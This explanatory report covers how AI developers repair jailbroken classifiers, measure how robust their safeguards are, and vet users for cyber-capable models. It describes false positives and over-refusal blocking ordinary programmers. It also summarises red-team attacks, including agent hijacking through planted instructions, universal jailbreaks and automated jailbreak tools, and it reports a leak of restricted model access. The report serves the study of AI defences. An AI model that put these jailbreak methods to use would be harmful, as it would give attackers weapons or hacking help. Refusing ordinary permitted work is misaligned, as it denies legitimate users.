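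According to Fable 5.1's system card, the technical document published with the model, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor. Its safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but still intervened more often than Opus 5's.

Anthropic's test results also give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by AI agents, the public Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while the less restricted Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, scored 60.9%. When the cybersecurity safeguards intervened during Fable 5.1's run, Opus 4.8 completed the task instead. paddo attributes the gap of 5.1 percentage points to the safeguards' effect on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Some of the gap could be chance variation between runs, but one would expect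 a lower score when a weaker model does some of the work.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. If these safeguards obstruct an organisation's work, it can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programs. Anthropic had recently expanded these programs, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

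## Fixing newly found jailbreaks: ChatGPT Agent and the research on fast repair

Fable 5's new classifier reached users 19 days after the model went offline. OpenAI has described a repair to ChatGPT Agent that took one business day, when customers were already using the product. ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, operates a web browser and other software to carry out tasks for its user.

### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

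According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers at CAISI, the US government centre that later tested Fable 5's safeguards, found two previously unknown security flaws in the released ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The flaws exposed individual users to ordinary cybercrime rather than creating a risk of catastrophe.

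CAISI's testers used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. At first they thought other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. The testers reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

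The attack depended partly on conventional software bugs, which probably explains much of the speed of the fix. An engineer can correct a bug and check that the attack now fails without retraining a model or working out how many harmless requests the change will block. OpenAI did not say exactly what it changed or whether CAISI tried the attack again. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, said the work led to concrete security improvements but referred readers to the companies' posts for details, so the one-day figure comes only from OpenAI.

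The UK AI Security Institute looked for more serious flaws, universal jailbreaks that would get the models to help with biological weapons. From May 2025, it attacked the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and of GPT-5, a model OpenAI released that August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans so they wouldn't keep interrupting the work.

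The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led engineers to change the product, for example by closing routes through which harmful text could enter or leave unmoderated. Others led OpenAI to correct how it enforced its policies, or to train its classifiers further on a particular weakness.

Teams from OpenAI and the institute met about once a week, and each time OpenAI strengthened a prototype, the institute attacked it again. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. Outside the test, those flags would probably have led OpenAI to ban the account before the attacker had finished.

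OpenAI gives no repair times for these reports. The weekly meetings suggest that many repairs took days or weeks, although delay mattered less for flaws testers found before release. VentureBeat reports that in other prelaunch testing of ChatGPT Agent, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks. Sixteen of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the company deployed fixes before releasing the product.

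### The repair loop

When the flaw lies in a classifier, the repair usually goes through seven steps.

1. The developer receives a report from a tester, a customer or its own monitoring.
2. Staff reproduce the attack and work out which part of the service failed. This can change the repair completely. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a case in *Constitutional Classifiers*, their account of Anthropic's first such system. One attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. In fact the classifier had caught the harmful answers, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) through after each flag. Retraining the classifier would have fixed nothing.
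3. They generate variants of the attack, usually by having another language model imitate it with different harmful requests. A classifier trained on the original alone may learn to recognise only its wording.
4. They retrain the classifier on the variants, mixed with harmless requests, or they adjust its threshold, which is the score above which it blocks. Lowering the threshold needs no training, but it blocks more harmless requests of every kind.
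5. They measure false positives by running the new classifier on ordinary traffic.
6. They release it.
7. They keep the attack as a regression test, which they run on every later version in case the old weakness returns.

In Anthropic's 2025 trials, training and evaluation took less than three hours, while deployment could add days. False positives can also take time to measure, because they are rare. Sharma and colleagues used a sample of 5,000 conversations. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers, a sample of that size would contain two or three refusals, too few to show whether a repair had doubled the rate. A developer needs hundreds of thousands of conversations to tell reliably.

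The first two steps vary most. If an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret, the loop may not start for months. Once a report arrives, staff have to agree that it matters, a step that held up Anthropic and the government in June 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a 24-hour program for investigating new findings and a plan to agree with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI also retested the model against the jailbreaks found in all its earlier testing periods.

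A developer can also repair its safeguards without anyone outside the company knowing whether the repair works. After the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify the final version because the version OpenAI had deployed had a configuration problem.

### What a classifier can learn from one example

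*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Anthropic researchers and academic colleagues, argued that because every known defence eventually fails, developers should also get good at repairing defences quickly. The researchers took six published jailbreaking methods and prepared an altered version of each, to represent an attacker who adapts an old method. They then showed the defence a few successful attacks and measured how often new attacks using the original and altered methods got through.

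The researchers tested attacks on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. Each had an input guard, a classifier that checks the user's request before the model answers. For every attack method, another language model wrote 1,000 imitations of the examples. The researchers compared five ways of using the imitations, and retraining the guard on them together with harmless requests worked best.

After retraining on a single example of each attack method, the guard cut the success rate of attacks by a factor of more than 240 when they used the original method, and by a factor of more than 15 when they used an altered version. The repair therefore carried over to new variants, but less effectively: for every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have worked before it, about 4 using the original method still worked, compared with about 64 using an altered version.

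Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the guard on the examples alone, 12% of attacks succeeded across both kinds of test. Adding all 1,000 imitations per method reduced this to about 1.3%. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to match, also worked well against familiar attacks, but its effectiveness dropped much more than the guard's when the attacks were altered.

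Refusals of harmless requests barely rose. Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold to keep them steady. They acknowledge that the result may look better than it should, because the retraining also fitted the guard to the collection of conversations they used to measure refusals.

The experiment was easier for the defence than real life is. The researchers chose the altered attacks themselves, whereas a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it gets past the repaired guard. They also assumed that the developer would detect successful jailbreaks afterwards. Peng and colleagues think fast repair is most useful if well-meaning people find most jailbreaks first, or if attackers try them on minor requests before moving to dangerous ones, since either would give the developer some warning.

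### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic has also tried to build classifiers that stop attacks nobody has reported yet. Its Constitutional Classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a written list of what they should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many harmless and harmful examples for training the classifiers. This also makes repairs easier, because staff can add a category to the list and generate new training data.

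Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and the results are easy to mix up. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through a bounty program, and about 183 actively took part. The program offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Software compared the answers participants obtained with those of a model without safeguards.

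The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). No submitted jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail that the unprotected model gave. At a similar level of detail, the most successful attacker got answers to six questions, and only by combining several jailbreaks. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to release.

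The second version, which covered only chemical weapons, cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% with a modest increase in refusals and computing. Software generated the attacks in that test, including 5,681 built with techniques missing from the training data, but paid attackers did not spend thousands of hours trying to break this version. The 2025 research therefore showed that one classifier was hard for people to break and that a different one was practical to run. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the resulting classifier wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is still a lot for a popular service.

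A year later, Anthropic came much closer to having both in one system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the disguised answers that had fooled the earlier design, as well as attacks that scatter a harmful request through harmless text. They had one classifier check the request and answer together, then looked for ways to do this with less compute.

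The researchers again paid people to attack each version, this time with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table shows how much computation each version uses relative to the earlier design.

| Version | Attack attempts | High-risk flaws | Attempts per flaw | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
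|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One check on request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| The same check after a cheaper first screen | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a first screen that reuses the model's internal calculations | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

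Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. Against the earlier design, they had found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. The final version's refusal rate was measured in a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifier scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but blocked nothing.

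The reduction in computing is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the attackers found so few flaws. If the final version were no better than the earlier design, attackers would find an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The comparison is also less certain because attackers vary in skill and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between rounds.

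Bounty programs also miss some jailbreaks. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but expert testers outside the program did, although Cunningham and colleagues say it took them substantial effort and automated tools.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each system help with biological misuse. The first system took them 10 minutes, because a publicly known technique worked. The second required a new technique and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

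By then the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and protection varied widely even within one model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, contrasts 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put most of their effort into biology, where misuse could be catastrophic and they can block many dangerous requests without upsetting many customers. More capable models are not automatically safer. Across the models in one public attack competition, scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks.

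The newest figures, from 2026, concern hacking. The institute needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 and hours to days to jailbreak Fable 5. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including long agent tasks.

These times don't show a steady trend. They cover different models and harms, and the attackers' tools have improved along with the defences. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team using an algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to an AI system that had refused to help, until the system gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert using such tools may make far more attempts in six hours than an expert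 did in 2024.

The time experts take to find a jailbreak is also a poor guide to how long an ordinary criminal would need. The institute's staff are professionals, and developers sometimes give them inside information and turn off account bans for them. A novice would take much longer, though a well-funded foreign intelligence service might not, even if it still had to avoid getting its accounts banned.

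For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI instead estimated how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a combination of known jailbreak techniques that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It did this by running several hundred thousand prompts built from those techniques. The estimated cost for Grok 4.5 was $24 in cybersecurity and $58 for an attack that worked in every domain. The estimate was above $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood FAR.AI's attacks. These estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from each result could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

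### Does repair only chase known attacks?

Critics of patching can point to a long record of failure. Peng and colleagues note that attackers have publicly broken the best defences within hours of release, and that a decade of research on protecting image-recognition systems from similar attacks achieved little. Their repair method worked much better on known attacks than on new ones. Attackers later found new ways around the 2025 classifiers, and government testers are still finding universal jailbreaks. On this evidence, no series of repairs will make a model safe from a capable team that keeps trying.

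OpenAI has some evidence that newer training carries over to unfamiliar attacks. On its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the fixed set of test prompts specifically to beat earlier models. But half of those prompts came from an attacker model that wasn't used in Astra's training, and Astra also did better than its predecessors against other unfamiliar attackers that changed their approach during a conversation. Because Astra is a new model, these results are stronger evidence about retraining refusals before a release than about patching a classifier afterwards.

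Patching can be worthwhile even if safeguards remain imperfect. Most people who might misuse a model are not experts and have limited time, so raising the time needed for a jailbreak from 10 minutes to 7 hours, or the cost from $58 to over $14,000, should deter many of them. Those who persist may get worse help from the jailbroken model. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

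Poor answers matter a lot in long projects. Sharma and colleagues assumed that an attacker using the best jailbreaks from their first test would get a detailed answer at 60% of the steps in a weapons project. If each step is independent, the chance of detailed answers at ten steps in a row is only 0.6%. An attacker who can ask again or fill gaps from other sources would have better odds. Poor answers are also less of an obstacle in hacking, because an attacker can run the code to see whether it works, while an amateur chemist may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one.

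A bigger problem is that only the first attacker has to find the jailbreak. Once someone publishes it, everyone else can copy it, as with the technique that broke the institute's first system in 10 minutes. Quick repair limits how long the copies work. Suppose a jailbreak takes 7 hours of expert work to find and lasts 10 days, the upper end of Anthropic's estimate for adjusting a classifier. That is 42 minutes of work for each day of access. If the developer repairs the classifier in one day, it becomes 7 hours. For a jailbreak that takes 10 minutes to find, the same repair raises the work only from 1 minute per day of access to 10, which would deter hardly anyone.

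Fast repair is therefore most useful for a model that is already hard to break, and against jailbreaks that circulate widely enough for the developer to hear of them. It does little against a skilled group that finds its own jailbreak and keeps it secret. Monitoring may catch such a group while it is still experimenting, which is what OpenAI expected would happen to anyone repeating the institute's work on GPT-5.

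Attackers who give up on one model may switch to another. FAR.AI argues that overall security depends largely on the weakest frontier models available, and two of the four it tested were easy to break. Repairing the strongest model reduces risk mainly where that model can do something dangerous that the others cannot.

That advantage is temporary. The UK institute expects dangerous abilities to become cheaper to reproduce, and it values strong safeguards mainly for the time they give society to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". In December 2025 it estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, repairing a hosted model will not keep attackers from getting that ability.

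## Verifying who the user is: OpenAI's trusted-access program

A repaired classifier applies to every user, so it blocks security specialists along with criminals when both send the same request. OpenAI has tried to tell them apart by checking who they are. Its program Trusted Access for Cyber opened in February 2026 and later became part of the Daybreak product line. The program gives vetted users versions of OpenAI's models that help with more hacking-related work. The danger is severe misuse, mainly attacks on important computer systems.

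OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or an intruder who wants to break in.

The restrictions on unverified users remove risk, and verification only exempts some people from them. A developer can keep stricter limits on the public if verification gives the people who most need the blocked abilities a way to get them.

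### From one identity check to several tiers

OpenAI was already piloting trusted access by invitation when it released the programming model GPT-5.2-Codex. The public program opened on 5 February 2026 with the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets which safeguards a model needs before release. Paid ChatGPT users could use it for ordinary programming immediately, according to *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026). OpenAI delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model on a large scale.

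Classifiers checked the traffic for signs of hacking, and the service sent suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, the service moved a user's whole account to the older model, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). Individuals could verify their identity on a website to reduce these interruptions. Companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation.

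| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Trusted Access for Cyber opens with GPT-5.3-Codex | – |
| 14 April | More tiers; GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model, for the highest | 68 |
| 7 May | Limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 |
| 10 August | Two named tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red; GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, with its advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group | 24 |

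The program ran as a pilot and then publicly for ten weeks before it had several tiers. After that, OpenAI could add a new model quickly. It added GPT-5.5-Cyber 23 days after the April expansion and two weeks after releasing GPT-5.5, the model on which GPT-5.5-Cyber was based. The August step took longer, but it reorganised the whole program and came with a newly trained model. These dates are only a rough guide to engineering time, because OpenAI timed most steps to coincide with new models.

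By April the program was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). A developer that already has such a program can probably add a tier within weeks of learning of a danger. A developer that must first collect identity documents will need longer, as Anthropic found in June when it could not check its users' nationality.

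GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical", the level above High. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A limited set of Daybreak organisations received it first, and ordinary customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the advanced hacking abilities for a smaller group of testers, which included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026). OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

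OpenAI said in September that Daybreak Blue members would get these abilities later, but under its November rules, most of them still got only the standard version of Astra. Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but it did so on GPT-6 Astra only for users whose organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself, so a verified identity was no longer enough to unlock the most capable models.

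### What OpenAI checks at each tier

The table shows the tiers as OpenAI described them on its help page in November 2026.

| Level | Who can get it | What the user gets | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone with a suitable account | Ordinary models with all safeguards | Automated monitoring |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some ordinary models | Identity or organisation, intended work, legal attestation, account security |
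| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Specialised hacking models that refuse little | Separate approval for advanced security testing |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations that OpenAI approves again for this model | A specialised model rated Critical | Verified security setup, approved project, approved network addresses |

Individuals prove their identity with a photo of a government document, which the company Persona processes (Willison, 2026, *14th April 2026*). They must also be at least 18. The document links the account to a real person, which makes it harder for someone to return under another name after a ban. It does not show the person's occupation or how they intend to use the model.

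OpenAI asks for more when an organisation applies. An administrator must submit the application, and OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security work, the tasks it wants help with and the workspace it will use. The company also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval.

Applicants then make legal attestations about their use, which is limited to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. A false statement gives OpenAI a reason to end access and might help in a later lawsuit, but it does not stop an attack. OpenAI does not describe any routine check with the owner of a system that a user wants to test. Identity documents do not show which systems users are targeting or whether they have permission, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5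 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that wider access would require more confidence about both.

Other checks protect the account after approval. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models needed a login that resists phishing, in which a fake website tricks someone into giving away a password. From 1 September, OpenAI required every individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a small device that the user needs to log in and that works only with the genuine website. Under the May rules, organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing.

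Software that uses the API identifies itself with a secret string of characters, which a thief can copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, the customer must therefore send requests from an approved project and an approved network address. A thief elsewhere on the internet cannot get access with the stolen string alone, but an intruder inside the customer's network might.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, have to switch it on for a request. An employee who uses the same account to write a report keeps the standard safeguards. These steps limit how much work runs with weaker safeguards, including work in which an attacker hijacks an agent or the agent makes a mistake.

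OpenAI also uses what it knows about an account to tighten restrictions. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of requests that could help either attackers or defenders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained the model to adjust what it refuses, so OpenAI does not need a separate model for these accounts.

### How much of the protection depends on vetting

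OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often the company's models complete advanced hacking requests, including requests to bypass login checks, gain higher privileges on a computer and combine several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed | Protection against a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% | Outer classifiers and the model's own refusals |
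| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | The model's own refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% | Weaker refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% | Very few refusals |

Blue removes the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol that block hacking-related requests, but it does not change the model's weights. Removing the classifiers would let through only five more of every 1,000 requests in this test, because the model itself refuses almost all of them. Blue mainly helps with more routine defensive work, such as analysing malware or investigating a break-in. OpenAI published no comparable completion rate for that work.

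An earlier demonstration with GPT-5.5 shows what each level of access allowed in May. OpenAI asked for code to exploit a publicly known flaw in React, a tool for building websites, to test a repair. The standard service refused. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When OpenAI then asked it to attack a live website, it instead offered safer ways to check for the flaw. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the live attack and tested its method on a local copy.

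By August, the specialised model went further. OpenAI asked its models for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser, which can let someone into a victim's online accounts without a password. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. A thief could use such a tool, but a security team with permission may also need it to show a client how a thief would operate.

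The 93-point gap between Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber therefore roughly measures how much protection moves from the model to the checks around it. If a criminal gets a Red account, the model will refuse only about one in twenty of these requests. Vetting has to keep such people out, and monitoring has to catch those who get in. OpenAI has not published how many impostors its vetting would reject or how quickly its monitoring detects misuse, so outsiders can't tell how much of the protection removed from the model these checks replace.

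The shift happened quickly within the top tier. The May version of GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused 42.7% of the requests, and security researchers complained. Three months later, its successor refused 5%. This was a clear improvement for honest customers, but it also meant that a dishonest customer could get most of what the model had previously refused to provide.

Blue probably carries more risk than the 2.0% figure suggests. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests. Those tests used different requests, so the two percentages can't be combined, but the result shows that the model's refusals are much weaker against someone who tries to get around them. On the standard service, such a person still has to evade the classifiers, while on Blue the main remaining obstacles are the vetting and the chance of being caught.

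ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. In the standard version, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber. Sol can therefore do advanced attack work with Blue access when it accepts the task, and whether it accepts seems to depend on the context and wording. GPT-5.6-Cyber is stronger on some other tests, but it differs mainly in refusing less.

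OpenAI designed and ran the completion test itself and did not say how many requests it contained. A completed request also does not necessarily produce a working attack. But the difference between 2% and 95% is too large for these limitations to change the basic conclusion.

### False flags and defenders without access

The classifiers around GPT-5.3-Codex also flagged ordinary programmers. On 12 February, a week after release, a paying user noticed that the model had become slower and seemed different. The user turned on detailed logs, found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead, and posted the evidence in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News. The user verified their identity but was later rerouted again. A software bug reportedly caused some of the early flags, and OpenAI fixed it.

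The service had not told users when it switched them to the older model. A discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes the company's plan to add notifications with a link to identity verification. Without a notice, a user may blame the model for poor work and never report the false positive, so OpenAI loses information it needs to correct the classifier.

Complaints continued after the program expanded. In August, a subscriber reported in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email* that ordinary work on web page layout had triggered the warning. Such reports show that false positives happen, but not how often. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company expects its API safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic, but gives no rate. OpenAI can also temporarily suspend API users after repeated flags.

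Starting with GPT-5.6, OpenAI made the intervention more visible. Users may see a message that their request needs extra safety checks, and can wait or try a faster but less capable model. Claude Fable 5 similarly passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Users still get worse service after a false positive, but they know why.

Vaughan advises people who regularly do security work to apply for trusted access instead of contesting each flag. That makes sense for a penetration tester, who will need the access anyway, but it is a poor solution for a web designer, who may have to give a government ID to an outside company because a classifier made a mistake.

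Some defenders cannot get the access they need even with valid documents. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although a few have it as an exception. This affects freelance researchers who look for flaws and volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software. They can apply for Blue, but under the November rules Blue alone does not reduce refusals on any Astra model.

OpenAI's partner program gives smaller organisations indirect access to its cyber models. Approved firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike can use Blue or Red to test and repair their customers' systems, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The partner keeps control of the model and agrees with the customer which systems it may test. A hospital without security specialists may benefit more from a partner's help than from its own access. However, customers have to pay for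 this help, and a volunteer project may have no budget.

Application reviews also take time, which defenders may not have during an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which Forlini notes OpenAI's own models carried out during a test. Defenders therefore need approval beforehand, so trusted access works best for organisations that expect attacks and have staff to prepare for them.

### Leaks, stolen accounts and missing records

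The clearest documented failure of restricted access happened at Anthropic in April 2026. The company had limited Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, to about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private online chat began using it on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report recounted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

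One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used this person's access, along with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, to guess where the model was located. The group did not use the model for cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg, but it still had access when the story appeared later that month. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

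Checking the 40 companies more carefully would not have prevented this, because the group got in through a contractor. The group's continued use also suggests that monitoring failed to identify the intruders, or at least to remove them. A developer therefore has to vet its suppliers and protect the places where the model runs, as well as choose trustworthy customers.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access through those companies and that adding more would make a leak more likely. Even very reliable users create a substantial risk when there are thousands of them. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance per year (an invented figure) of leaking access or losing control of an account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in a year among *n* people is then 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 18% for 200 people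 and 95% for 3,000.

Lindner also concluded that China must already have obtained the model. The incident is weak evidence for that because the group had an insider's help. However, a foreign intelligence service could also recruit an insider.

Hardware keys make it harder to break into an account by stealing its password through a fake website. They are less useful when malware controls a computer where the owner is already logged in, and they do not stop an approved user from selling access. OpenAI bans resale and forbids members to pass outsiders' requests through their accounts, but it has to detect violations to enforce these rules.

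There appears to be no public record of a comparable breach of Daybreak. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI has not published how many applications it rejected, how many approvals it withdrew or how many accounts thieves took over. Victims of an attack may also never learn which model the attacker used.

Detecting misuse is harder when OpenAI keeps no records. Some business customers have Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not store their requests and answers. Security firms have good reason to want this, because their work can contain clients' passwords, private code and details of unrepaired flaws. But it also prevents staff from reviewing conversations later. A patient attacker can also split a project into many requests that each look harmless, so that only someone who compares them can see the pattern.

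OpenAI said in April that it might limit permissive models for customers with such arrangements. It also warned that it may know less about who is using a model and why when customers reach it through another company's platform. By November, Amazon's cloud service offered GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access and GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI has tried to compensate for the loss of visibility by checking individual requests. When an organisation has Zero Data Retention, the API can block suspicious requests as they arrive, as well as limit the account. To use GPT-6 Cyber, these customers must also set up Private Safety Processing. Daybreak approval does not automatically include Zero Data Retention. These rules reduce the loss of visibility, but checking single requests is still less effective than reviewing an account's history.

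### The approved-customer release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, the day Mythos 5 returned to selected US organisations, OpenAI used a much coarser restriction. At the Trump administration's request, it released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, to only a small group of customers. There were roughly 20, and OpenAI did not name them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each one individually. OpenAI's announcement says only that the company had told the government about the customers' participation.

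Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order allowing the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and officials had not finished designing the process. The customer list was a temporary measure while OpenAI and the administration worked out a more regular procedure.

An allowlist for a whole model is simple to operate because the developer does not need a classifier that can tell attack from defence or have to verify millions of identities. Members of the public cannot misuse the model unless they steal or borrow access, but they also lose harmless uses such as writing a letter or studying biology. Trusted Access for Cyber withholds far less, because unverified users can still use the ordinary model for most work.

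In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this arrangement the long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from ordinary users, companies, security teams and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the restriction because it expected this to be the surest route to a broad release within weeks. The company also had a commercial interest in selling to more than 20 customers, but that does not make its objection wrong. The approval criteria and the names of those approved were not public, so a rejected company would have struggled to challenge the decision.

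OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview how often its safeguards interrupted legitimate work and whether customers could still finish their tasks. Twenty carefully chosen customers can reveal such problems, but they may miss many unusual uses and reveal little about how criminals will behave. To test for criminal misuse, OpenAI used outside testers and automated attacks. The automated attacks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a type of processor used for AI.

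OpenAI limited access before general release in both this preview and the September launch of Astra. Few customers depended on the new models yet, and OpenAI did not have to withdraw them from the public. The releases therefore provide little evidence of how quickly a company can restrict a model that millions of people already use. The rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex is a closer example, because users lost access to a model they were already using and had to verify their identity to get it back.

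### Arguments for and against unequal access

Policy researchers call deliberately favouring defenders "differential access". The main argument for it is that if defenders get a new ability before attackers do, they can find and repair flaws while few others can exploit them. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in V8, and Google fixed it. Everyone who installs the updated browser benefits, including people who could never get Red access.

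This argument is strongest for organisations whose work protects many others, such as the makers of browsers and operating systems. Giving them access can reduce harm more than giving the same access to randomly chosen companies. The argument also justifies including volunteers who maintain widely used software, even if they cannot supply the paperwork a large company can.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system that could let an attacker gain higher privileges. Someone still has to confirm and repair these flaws, and users have to install the updates. If that takes longer than open-weight models need to catch up, defenders lose much of their advantage.

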